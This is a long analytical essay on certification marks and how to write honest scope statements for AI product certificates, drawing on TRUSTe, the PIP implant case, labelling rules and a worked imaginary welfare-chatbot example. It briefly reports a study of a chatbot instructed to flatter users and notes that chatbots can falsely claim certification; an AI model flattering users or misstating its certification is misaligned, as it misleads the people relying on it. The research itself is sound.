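Refusing applicants costs a certifier money, because makers pay for certification. A refused maker pays no renewal fee the next year and may go to a more lenient certifier. Users harmed by a wrong decision pay the certifier nothing and seldom find out about it. The temptation to be lenient may be greater at SGS and AIUC, because each owns the scheme it certifies for.

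A certifier also has a long-term reason to be strict, because a mark that appears on bad products should eventually lose its value. That reason is weaker if the public is slow to notice.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose there are 2,000 tutoring apps, of which 1,400 (70%) are good. The certifier passes 95% of the good apps that apply and fails the rest by mistake. The table shows how the value of the mark depends on how many bad apps the certifier passes and on who applies.

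| Who applies | Bad apps passed | Apps with the mark | Good apps among the marked | Good apps among the unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 1,390 | 96% | 11% |
| Everyone | 80% | 1,810 | 73% | 37% |
| Half the good makers, all the bad ones | 80% | 1,145 | 58% | 86% |
| Half the good makers, all the bad ones | 10% | 725 | 92% | 58% |

In the second row, a parent who picks a marked app is hardly better off than one who picks at random, since 70% of all apps are good. But the lenient certifier has 420 more customers than the strict one in the first row. If each pays $5,000 a year, the lenient certifier takes in an extra $2.1 million a year.

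In the third row, the mark has become a warning, and parents would do much better with an unmarked app. This can happen through adverse selection, where good makers already have a reputation and see little point in paying for an audit, while bad makers need a reason for people to trust them.

A mark is evidence that an app is good only if good apps are more likely than bad ones to receive it. If all makers of bad apps apply and 80% of them pass, compared with 95% of good applicants, more than 84% of good makers must apply to meet this condition (0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84). If only 10% of bad applicants pass, 11% of good makers is enough. A strict certifier's mark can therefore be evidence of a good app even when few good makers apply.

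An outsider can learn little about how good a certifier is from the share of applicants it refuses. The certifier in the third row refuses 155 of its 1,300 applicants, or 12%, but a perfect certifier would refuse the same share if 12% of its applicants were bad. An outsider can't tell the two apart without knowing how many of the applicants were bad.

Withdrawal matters as much as refusal when products change. Suppose a certifier starts with only good apps, and one in ten of those still good goes bad each year. If it never withdraws a mark, 27% of its marked apps are bad after three years. If it checks every year and withdraws the mark from eight in ten of the bad apps, fewer than 3% of marked apps are bad just after each check.

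### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

In the 2000s, TRUSTe's privacy seal was the best known on the web, and eBay and Microsoft displayed it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the sites that carried the seal deserved it.

Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in every web form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

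Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to carry the seal (third row of the table). The difference remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity, and when the comparison covered only sites that offered downloads or collected email addresses.

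None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests years later, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. The 3.4% covers all members, while the 5.4% covers only those among the most visited sites. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so the early members' good reputation helped sell the seal to later, worse ones.

One reasonable objection to the comparison is that TRUSTe's seal was about privacy. Its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users treat such seals as a general sign of good business practice. He is probably right, but then some of the 50 sites are evidence that users misread the seal, not that TRUSTe failed to enforce its rules.

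TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first published them. It said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. The second point is fair, because a certifier that gets bad applicants to improve has less need to refuse them. The 12% figure doesn't show that TRUSTe was strict, since the lenient certifier in the third row of the table also refuses 12% of applicants.

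TRUSTe's record on privacy itself is harder to defend. In 2004, after complaints from users, it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later uncovered, through litigation, that the company had sold the names, addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users, against its own privacy policy. Edelman also found a report of only two revoked certificates in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

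The Better Business Bureaus offered a stricter seal, BBBOnLine, at a similar price. They examined applicants in detail and admitted only members of a local bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, which is what one would expect from closer checks, though the number is too small to rule out luck. The seal did poorly in the market. It built up a backlog, had issued 631 certificates when Edelman counted, and then closed to new applicants. The bureaus' other seal had about 50,000 members, who were checked less closely and whom Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy.

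### Yearly checks that did not take place

In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, took action against TRUSTe, alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly checks of companies with its seal between 2006 and January 2013, while telling visitors to its website that it checked every such company each year. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 and let its clients go on describing it as a non-profit.

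TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive expressed regret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) unanimously approved the final order, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies or who takes part in its programmes, and requires it to keep records of its work on children's privacy for ten years.

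The payment comes to less than $200 for each missed check. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reported that consumer groups called it far too low to deter anyone. The FTC answered that it was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it never carried out. If so, TRUSTe may have kept the rest of the money. But any later breach of the order could cost up to $16,000 per violation.

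The agency objected that TRUSTe had broken a specific promise to the public. The case did not depend on whether the sites were any good. A certifier that puts "checked every month" on a badge runs the same legal risk if it misses a month. It would be harder to test whether a certifier had kept its promise if the badge said only "trustworthy".

### The implants with the wrong gel

The breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) are a harder case, because certifiers of medical devices act under public law and PIP committed fraud. Between 2001 and 2010, PIP sold around a million implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. The implants carried the CE mark, and the German company TÜV Rheinland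 was the notified body responsible. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

Courts have disagreed about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Mezher (2017) explains in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the judgment clarified the role of these bodies but did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

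France's highest court sent the question back to the appeal courts in October 2018. TÜV Rheinland said at the time that the fraud had been "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018). But in February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV should have seen the gap between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports. The court ordered payment of €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women.

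Three months later the Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent, but it dismissed the claims of many plaintiffs, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stresses. The highest court ruled on the case again in May 2023. In January 2024 another court awarded nothing to 714 of 1,319 plaintiffs and more than €10 million to the other 605, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). That averages roughly €16,500 for each of the 605.

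German courts have consistently found for the certifier. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions against claimants, as well as rejected claims in Belgium, Italy and Spain. These are the company's own figures, but they fit the general pattern. A certifier can follow the prescribed steps closely enough to satisfy many courts while a fraud goes on for nine years, even though a patient who saw the CE mark would have assumed that somebody had checked the gel.

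The gel accounts have a fairly close parallel in AI. Auditors could catch a company that secretly answers customers with a cheaper model by comparing its bills from the model supplier with the number of questions its customers ask. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of medical devices unannounced at least once every five years, which is clearly better than no surprise visits but still too rare for an app that changes every week.

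### When a doubtful certifier hurts the company it certified

TRUSTe's customers included careful companies, and a certifier's bad reputation can spread to them. In *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024), 757 American adults looked at the website of a fictional cloud storage service with a fictional "Trusted Cloud" seal. About 600 of them then read one of four versions of a magazine article, which presented the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not.

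People who read any criticism believed in the seal less and mistrusted its issuer more than people who read a wholly favourable article. Participants who read that the seal was reliable but its issuer was not credible rated the seal about as unreliable as those who read criticism of both.

Participants who mistrusted the issuer more also tended to mistrust the storage company more, partly because they suspected the company of using the seal to manipulate them. Lins and colleagues call this a "boomerang effect". Even leaving aside that suspicion, the link was moderate, and one standard deviation more mistrust in the issuer was associated with 0.29 of a standard deviation more mistrust in the company.

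Everyone in the experiment saw the seal, so the experiment can't show whether a company is worse off with a doubted seal than with none. The researchers also measured all the attitudes in one sitting, so people who had come to dislike the company may have rated the issuer lower for that reason. The articles accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how much people mistrusted the issuer.

Still, the result gives careful makers a reason to want a certifier that refuses careless ones, but careless makers probably have much less to fear from it. The participants became sceptical after reading an article the researchers gave them, and most users of an AI product will never read one about its certifier. Edelman notes that a worthless seal can stay profitable as long as there are enough such users to cover its cost.

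### Checking the certifier

Accreditation should rule out the worst conflicts of interest and the least qualified auditors. But accreditors also charge the certifiers they supervise, so they have a milder conflict of interest of their own. Official status doesn't guarantee vigilance either, since TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body throughout the PIP years.

The system in which accounting firms review one another's work is under some strain. In May 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* described guidance for reviewers of SOC 2 data-protection audits. Demand for these audits has grown, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wants reviewers to watch for the risks that come with firms doing more of them. The AICPA is also AIUC's partner in certifying AI agents, so AI certificates may soon face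 the same problem.

An accreditor could measure leniency directly by sending the certifier products it knows are bad. Of 20 such products, a strict certifier like the one in the first row of the table would pass about two and a lenient one about 16. This test should be easier with AI than with breast implants, because an engineer can take a sound tutoring app, make it give wrong geometry answers and submit it under another name.

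Public registers also help against forgery, since anybody can copy a logo. Lins and colleagues describe websites that show real seals without permission or seals from organisations that do not exist. They recommend that a seal link to a page where users can confirm that the company holds it. A forger can build that page too, so the link protects only people who notice whose web address it leads to. An app store or a browser could check the address for users. A chatbot can also falsely tell a user that it is certified, even if its maker never intended it to.

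A register that lists only current holders, as the Alliance for Audited Media's does, can expose a fake mark but can't show whether the certifier ever withdraws one. To show that, it would also have to list the companies that lost the mark, with dates and reasons. Publishing the names of refused applicants is riskier, because good makers who were unsure of passing might not apply, and the table shows what that can do to a mark. The certifier could publish the number of refusals instead.

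Edelman also suggests publishing users' complaints about certified companies, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. It would be better if someone other than the certifier published them. TRUSTe did not update its own complaint reports from June 2004 to spring 2006, and corrected this only after Edelman circulated a draft of the study.

### Making the certifier pay for its mistakes

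The remedies so far depend on somebody watching the certifier. Another approach is to make bad decisions expensive for the certifier, so that it has its own reason to refuse a mark.

Good Housekeeping, an American magazine, voluntarily backs its seal with a limited warranty, promising to replace a defective product or refund the buyer. TRUSTe, by contrast, stated in its terms that users could not rely on its certifications.

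A warranty gives a certifier a financial reason to refuse doubtful applicants. Suppose a certifier earns $10,000 from each applicant it passes and nothing from those it refuses, and would owe $50,000 in refunds if every buyer of a bad product claimed. Passing a product is then profitable on average only if the chance that it is bad is below one in five. But if only one buyer in ten notices the fault and claims, the refunds come to $5,000, and the certifier profits even from products it knows to be bad.

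A warranty suits a toaster, which visibly stops working, better than an AI system with hidden faults, such as a tutoring app that leaks pupils' data. A refund is also worth nothing to the user of a free chatbot or to a rejected job applicant. Edelman doubts that certifiers will offer guarantees voluntarily, because closer checks and payouts both cost money.

The law can impose something similar by holding a careless certifier liable. Edelman recommends this for the most egregious mistakes, because a certifier can otherwise ignore the consequences of being wrong. But liability can work slowly. In the PIP case, the women had physical injuries, lawyers and thousands of fellow plaintiffs, yet some waited until 2024, 14 years after the fraud came to light. A person whom an AI system treated unfairly would first have to discover it, and then prove that a better audit would have prevented it.

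Liability also raises the price of certification. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, by the international law firm CMS, predicts that notified bodies will need more insurance, take longer over applications and charge more for audits, with the costs eventually reaching consumers. Some of this is desirable, since slower audits may be more careful. Higher fees will keep some good makers out, but as the last row of the table shows, a mark can still work without them if the certifier is strict.

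Insurance could combine several of these incentives. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and an offer to insure companies against damage by AI agents. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC argues that companies hesitate to use AI because they don't know which tools to trust or who will be responsible for mistakes. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes harm loses money by certifying a bad one. Over time, its claims records would also show which certified agents fail.

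This works only if the company that grants the certificate bears a good part of the losses itself. If it passes the risk to another insurer and earns a commission on each policy, it gains twice by granting the certificate. Any insurance payout also goes first to the business that bought the policy. A customer whose refund the AI agent mishandled is compensated only if she notices the error and claims against that business.

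Insurers may not want the risk. American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay on claims involving AI, according to press reports cited by S&P Global. Specialist firms see a business opportunity, but no one has many years of claims data from which to set a price. Until insurers have that data, a certified agent's insurance is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

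In August, KPMG (2026) announced that its platform aIQ Capture had earned AIUC's certificate after more than 900 technical tests. A customer judging that certificate would learn more from how many agents AIUC has refused, how many certificates it has withdrawn and how many claims its insurance has paid than from the test count.

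## How to write a scope statement, and whether people understand it

KPMG's 900 tests mean little to a customer without a written statement of which product they covered, which uses they excluded and when the result expires. Certifiers of factories and operating systems have written such text for decades, and regulators have rules for some of it.

### Naming what the certificate covers

People often take a company's certificate as a verdict on its product, and certifiers already have a rule against encouraging this. The rule is in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2015) still lists the June 2015 edition, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* lists certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, among those that 17021-1 covers. The rule mainly requires that there be "no ambiguity, in the mark or accompanying text" about what the certifier certified,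 wording that appears in *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies.

Under European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), a dairy with a certified management system can't print the certifier's mark on a milk bottle, but it can print a sentence about its management system, as long as the sentence isn't about the milk. According to training slides from the International Accreditation Service, an American accreditor, the sentence must name the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier, and must not imply that the product is certified (IAS, 2021). In *Use of Certification Marks and Symbols Requirements* (2024), the certifier BM TRADA gives its clients a model sentence for shipping boxes, stating that the product comes from a plant whose management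 system meets a named standard.

An app has no packaging, but it may have a web page. Bureau Veritas, a large French certifier, lets clients show its mark on a web page about a product but may require an explanatory statement beside it. The rule should probably be stricter inside a chat window. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats an identification plate fixed to a machine as part of the machine, and a badge beside a chatbot's name looks much more like that plate than like a leaflet in the box. A certifier that accepted this comparison would forbid the badge and allow a sentence such as "The company behind this chatbot has a certified system for managing its AI (ISO/IEC 42001)."

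These rules bind accredited certifiers, who pass them on to clients by contract. A certifier without accreditation may have no such rules. A customer who sees a misplaced badge can complain to the certifier but can't enforce the contract herself.

For products, the strictest model comes from computer security. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. Its certificates apply only to a specific version and release of a product "in its evaluated configuration", and they state that they are not an endorsement. Microsoft's October 2002 certificate for Windows 2000 covered the system with Service Pack 3 and one named fix. The security requirements behind it assumed a well-managed organisation whose users were not hostile, conditions that the open internet does not meet.

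Microsoft released Service Pack 4 the following June. Customers who installed it were probably safer, but they no longer had the certified version. If an AI certifier copied this wording exactly, a chatbot updated weekly would lose its mark after a week. A scope statement for AI therefore also has to specify which changes end its validity and which don't.

### How close the words must be to the mark

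Accurate wording may not help if it is too far from the logo. The FTC's Green Guides, which advise companies on environmental advertising, illustrate this with an invented product that carries a globe icon and the name "EarthSmart". The text in force in June 2026 is in *Certifications and seals of approval* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations. In the example, the certifier has checked only the product's chemical emissions during use. The FTC expects shoppers to conclude that the product has far-reaching environmental benefits and that EarthSmart certified them all, so the icon alone would be deceptive. It would not be deceptive if the seal itself read "EarthSmart Certified for reduced chemical emissions during product usage".

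A second invented seal, "Environment Approved", is based on 35 properties, too many to print. The FTC accepts a web link to the details if the seal itself makes clear that it refers only to specific and limited benefits, for example by noting that virtually all products affect the environment, and includes everything a shopper needs to avoid being misled. By this reasoning, a "Trusted AI" badge would be deceptive even if it linked to an honest page.

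Under the guides, a company that displays a seal is also responsible for having evidence for everything the seal reasonably conveys, even if an independent certifier awarded it. The guides cover only environmental claims, but they interpret a general ban on deceptive practices that also applies to AI products. If shoppers take "trustworthy" to mean that a chatbot's answers are right, its maker would need evidence that they are.

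The European Union leaves less room for putting explanations behind links. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), whose rules on vague green claims have applied since 27 September 2026, bars sellers from calling packaging "climate-friendly" unless the product has officially recognised environmental performance or the seller explains the claim clearly and prominently on the same medium, such as the same packet or web page. The European Commission's preliminary, non-binding *Questions & Answers* (2026) places the explanation next to the claim or inside it. If there is no space to explain a claim, the seller should generally not make it.

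This ban doesn't cover vague words on a certified label, although a seller who uses them can still break the general rules against misleading consumers. The directive is stricter about who backs a label. Its rules on this cover any voluntary trust mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Social characteristics include equal treatment, respect for human rights and ethical commitments. An "ethical AI" mark based on checks for bias could well be covered, though courts have had only two months to consider the question.

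If such a mark qualifies, its scheme must publish its terms, admit any company able to meet them, and have a procedure for withdrawing the label. A third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the labelled company must monitor compliance. The European Commission thinks the owner and the monitor must therefore be separate legal entities. If the directive covers the Digital Trust Label, which has a heading for fair user interaction, SGS could no longer both own the scheme and audit for it while companies displayed the label to consumers in the EU.

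The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggested a compromise for smart cameras, baby monitors and other connected household devices in its *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) Products* (2022). The device would carry one yes-or-no label with a web address or a scannable code. NIST wants a full address, because a shortened one hides who runs the site. The linked site would give the date of the award, the way to complain, and a statement of what the label "means and does not mean".

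NIST gives as examples of that statement that the label reduces risk without eliminating it, that it is not an endorsement, and that labelled products "are not necessarily more secure than unlabeled products". The last is frank, and would surprise most shoppers, who presumably look for a security label because they expect the labelled camera to be safer. By the FTC's test, a fact that shoppers need to avoid being misled belongs on the box, but NIST requires the statement only online.

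### Saying what nobody checked

In 2022, Singapore launched AI Verify, a set of tests that companies can run on their own AI systems. *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), from the country's Ministry of Communications and Information, warned that the tests don't guarantee that a system is completely safe or free from risks or biases. The same is true of any test, so the warning doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

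AI Verify Foundation, which now looks after AI Verify, has written a more useful scope statement for a newer programme that accredits AI testing firms. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists what the assessment leaves out: process or audit governance, changes made after the assessment, continuing monitoring, and risks from different deployments, evolving behaviour or connections to other companies' systems. Accreditation lasts 12 months. A company that hires an accredited tester can use the list to arrange separate checks for whatever is missing.

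The results in a scope statement need to be worded as carefully as the exclusions. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what the AI Verify toolkit produces, using an invented company and a mock model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The 71-page report identifies the model file, the test data and the time of completion. Its summary gives a score of 3 out of 3 for "tests successfully run", which means that the software finished running three tests. In one of them, the model was 50% accurate, the same as a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and its accuracy fell to 26% when the software altered the data. The invented company had also answered "no" to 29 of 85 questions about its procedures. If a company copied "3 out of 3" onto its website, nearly every reader would take it to mean that the model had passed.

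### Do people take the words in?

The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. Schwartz and Woloshin, who ran the Dartmouth survey on drug approval, worked with Gilbert Welch to design a "drug facts box", a one-page table modelled on the nutrition label. It names the drug's purpose and who should consider taking it, then compares outcomes for people who took it with outcomes for people who took a placebo. Their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta did most of what a scope statement should do. It showed that people who took the drug fell asleep 15 minutes sooner and slept 37 minutes longer than people on a placebo, and it warned that the drug was new, so its long-term safety was uncertain.

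Two randomised trials, published in 2009, tested the box. In each, adults across the United States received real advertisements for two drugs. The control group's advertisements came with the usual page of dense medical small print, while the other group's came with a facts box instead. The first trial, with 231 people, used two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better than the other. The second, with 219 people, used two drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes.

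| Result | Usual small print | Facts box |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was a lot more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug for themselves | 31% | 68% |
| Gave the right size for the benefit of a cholesterol drug | 9% | 72% |

In the control group of the second trial, 65% overestimated the cholesterol drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more. Everyone saw the same glossy front of the advertisement, so a good table can correct the impression an advertisement leaves. Part of the improvement reflects how bad the usual small print was. Participants had also agreed to read the material, and their choice of drug was hypothetical.

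A warning on American dietary supplements has done much worse. Since 1994, a maker that claims its pills "support memory" has had to add that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to treat any disease. In experiments published in 2007, Tonya Dodge and Annette Kaufman found that this notice did little to change how safe or effective people thought a supplement was. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded that the notices "do not reliably communicate the intended issues". This fits the FDA survey in which a quarter of respondents thought that the agency approves supplements, despite decades of these notices.

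The facts box compares numbers for a particular drug with those for an alternative. The supplement notice is the same on a harmless vitamin and a useless memory pill, so it doesn't help shoppers choose between them. Because the notice never changes, people have little reason to keep reading it. "AI can make mistakes", the line below many chat windows, has the same weakness.

### A warning people believed but did not act on

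Researchers have now tested a more specific AI warning. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people described a real conflict in their own lives to a chatbot and exchanged eight messages with it. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. Participants saw one of four versions of the chat window:

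- no label
- a banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a banner adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong
- the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The banner stayed on the screen throughout. Participants then rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or do something else to repair the situation.

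The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's willingness to use it again. The largest change was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust among people who saw the shorter warning. At that size, about 57 in 100 people without a label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw that warning, compared with 50 in 100 if the warning had no effect. Neither warning reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

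The second half of this result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter. They estimated that the longer warning reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.09, but the data are compatible with a reduction as large as 0.20, so they don't rule out a useful effect. The estimate is also close to the 0.11 fall in trust in the chatbot's performance, which was statistically significant. The evidence is firmer on willingness to make amends, which the longer warning changed by 0.01 in the wrong direction, and the data rule out an improvement larger than 0.09.

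One possible explanation is that a warning changes what people think when they stop to judge the chatbot, but flattery works by making them feel understood, and no banner reduced that feeling. Another is that people accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they are flattered themselves. The researchers also suggest that a label may make people feel they understand the system, which can increase their reliance on it.

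Part of the lesson for scope statements is when to show them. The warning applied equally to all eight replies, so it couldn't help anyone decide which one to discount. A user can recognise when "not tested on Pension Credit" applies, because she is asking about Pension Credit. The chatbot could show the statement then, or refuse the question and give her an adviser's number. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly recommend improving the model's behaviour as well as its labels. Nobody seems to have tested yet whether a warning at the right moment works better than a permanent one.

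### What to put in

A scope statement for an AI product needs nine parts, several of which follow directly from the existing rules. It should name the product, its version, the intended use, the intended users, and the standard, which anybody should be able to read. It should also give the date of the test, the date the mark expires, and the events that would end it sooner, and list what the certifier did not check.

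The facts box shows how to present the remaining core item, the tests and their results. Readers need a figure for the product and another for what they would otherwise have used, because they can't tell whether 91% is good without a comparison. The figures should count what happened to people who used the product, since Bean and colleagues found that medical chatbots did far better alone than when people used them. Plain frequencies such as "91 in 100" are easy to picture, but in a later trial by Woloshin and Schwartz, people understood percentages slightly better than frequencies out of 1,000. Frequencies out of 100 are easy to read as percentages, and using them throughout saves readers the arithmetic of comparing "1 in 8" with "3 in 50".

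The statement should also identify the certifier and who paid for the certification. The FTC doesn't require companies to disclose a reasonable fee, because it thinks consumers expect them to pay for certification. That makes sense for photocopy paper, the product in its example, but some certifiers of AI also sell advice, insurance or membership to the companies they certify, and few users would guess that. A sentence about the fee and any other business between the certifier and the company would take little room on a full page, though it may not deserve space on the badge.

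The last part covers where people can check that the mark is genuine, where they can complain and whether they can claim compensation. NIST also asks for a complaints contact.

### One statement at three lengths

Suppose a company called Entitle offers a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits in England, and a certifier called Wexcombe Testing has tested it. Both are imaginary, as are the figures below. Wrong advice could cost a user several hundred pounds, and she is unlikely to know it is wrong.

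The mark shows Wexcombe's logo and 14 words:

> November 2026 test: 9 in 10 Universal Credit answers right. Other benefits not tested.

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. The second sentence takes up almost a third of the wording, and a marketing department would want to cut it. It deserves the space because the chatbot will readily answer questions about other benefits, and most people will never go further than the mark. In the eye-tracking study of web seals, about 38% of shoppers never looked at one. If one in ten of the others tapped the mark, only about 6 users in 100 would see the next layer, which has 80 words:

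> In November 2026, 600 adults asked Entitle 5.1 about their own Universal Credit. About 91 in 100 got the right answer, compared with 72 in 100 using the government website. On questions about self-employed income, only 68 in 100 Entitle users got the right answer. Wexcombe did not test other benefits, other languages or data protection. This mark ends on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the AI model changes. Entitle paid for the test. You can check the mark, complain or see the full results on Wexcombe's register.

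The full page is for the few who want everything.

| Part | Wexcombe's text |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Entitle 5.1, on Entitle's own website and phone app. This page does not cover versions that other companies offer under their own names. |
| Use and users | Adults in England who ask in English about their own Universal Credit. Entitle gives information. It cannot make or change a claim. |
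| Standard | Wexcombe Advice Standard 2, free to read on our website. At least 85 in 100 users must end up with the right answer, and they must do no worse than people using the government website. |
| Tests and results | We divided 1,200 adults who claim Universal Credit, or expect to, into two groups at random. With Entitle, 546 of 600 ended up with the right answer (91 in 100). With the government website, 432 of 600 did (72 in 100). Benefits advisers marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Of the 60 Entitle users who asked about self-employed income, 41 were right (68 in 100). In 11 of the 600 cases, Entitle's mistake would have cost the person more than £50 a month. We also tried 300 times to make Entitle reveal another user's details. It never did, but the true rate could still be almost 1 in 100. |
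| Date and expiry | We tested from 2 to 20 November 2026. The mark ends on 31 March 2027, because benefit rates change in April. |
| What ends it sooner | A new underlying AI model, a new tool that lets Entitle send claims, or a score below 90% on our monthly retest of 300 questions. We then remove the mark from the app within a day. |
| Not checked | Every other benefit, including Pension Credit and disability benefits. Appeals. Languages other than English. Users under 18. Conversations of more than 20 messages. How Entitle stores and uses what you type. |
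| Certifier and payment | Wexcombe Testing. Entitle paid us £38,000 and would have paid the same if it had failed. We sell it nothing else. In 2026 we refused 9 of 31 applicants and withdrew 4 marks. |
| Verify, complain, claim | Entry 417 in our public register. Report a wrong answer there and we will reply within ten working days. If wrong advice cost you money, Entitle's terms allow a claim of up to £500. We pay no compensation ourselves. A free benefits adviser can check any answer before you act on it. |

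A certifier could add that the 91%, which comes from 600 users, has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The figure for self-employed people comes from only 60 users, so it could easily be 10 points too low or too high. It still belongs on the page, because a self-employed cleaner would otherwise rely on the 91%. Entitle could also show her the lower figure as soon as she mentions being self-employed.

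The certificate expires in March because the government changes the rates in April, and Entitle would then start to give wrong amounts even if nobody touched the software. A certifier of a maths app would not have this reason to choose a March expiry date.

Competitors could also use the page against Entitle. One of them could run its own test on Pension Credit and publish the result, which would be good for users. So Entitle might prefer a certifier that publishes less, and a strict certifier can't do much about that unless shops, app stores or regulators ask for all nine parts.

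### Three claims rewritten

A certifier can use the same parts to fix existing wording. The claims below are typical of AI marks on sale, but the audits behind them are hypothetical.

| Claim | What happened | Honest version |
|---|---|---|
| "ISO 42001 certified", beside an insurer's chatbot | A certifier audited the insurer's system for managing AI | "Our company has a certified system for managing its AI (ISO/IEC 42001). Nobody has certified this chatbot." |
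| "Trustworthy AI", on an app that assesses medical symptoms | Auditors checked encryption, consent and the deletion of records | "Auditors checked how we protect your health data in June 2026. They did not check whether our medical answers are right." |
| "Independently tested: zero harmful answers", on a homework app | In January, testers tried 300 times, in English, to get a harmful answer from version 2 and got none. The app is now on version 6 | "In January, testers tried 300 times, in English, to get a harmful answer from version 2. They got none. You have version 6, which nobody has tested." |

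The first rewrite goes further than ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids the insurer to imply that its chatbot is certified but doesn't require it to say that the chatbot isn't. The denial is worth adding because the name of the standard doesn't show that it covers companies. It also makes the sentence less attractive, so an insurer may decide to leave the whole sentence out of the chat window, which would be a fair result.

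People who use a symptom app have good reason to care who sees their records, and the second rewrite still addresses that concern directly. Without its second sentence, the rewrite would still be true, but the studies of labels suggest that the statement about data protection would lead some users to trust the medical advice more.

No company would print the third rewrite, so the badge should be removed. An expiry date would have done this without any argument about who was to blame.

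### Ask readers what the mark leaves out

The usual way to test a label is to ask people whether they find it clear or what they think it means. People can answer the second question by repeating the label's words, even if they believe the mark covers more than it does. To find out whether they believe that, a certifier has to ask them what the mark does not cover.

The researchers could show people Entitle's opening screen for a few seconds, as it appears on a phone, without drawing attention to the mark. They would then take the screen away and present a list of statements. Wexcombe checked some of these, such as "People who asked about Universal Credit usually got the right answer". It did not check others, such as "Answers about Pension Credit are usually right" or "Entitle keeps your messages private". For each statement, participants would choose "checked", "not checked" or "don't know".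 The important number is the share who choose "checked" for statements that Wexcombe did not check.

Three groups would see different versions of the screen: no mark, the logo alone, and the logo with the 14 words. The first group is needed because some people assume an official body has checked everything, even without a mark. Suppose 20% of that group think somebody has tested the answers on Pension Credit, compared with 35% of those who see the logo alone and 25% of those who see the logo with the words. The words would have removed two-thirds of the false impression the logo created. With 400 people in each group, the researchers would have nearly a nine in ten chance of detecting that fall from 35% to 25%. Wexcombe should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to call any improvement a success.

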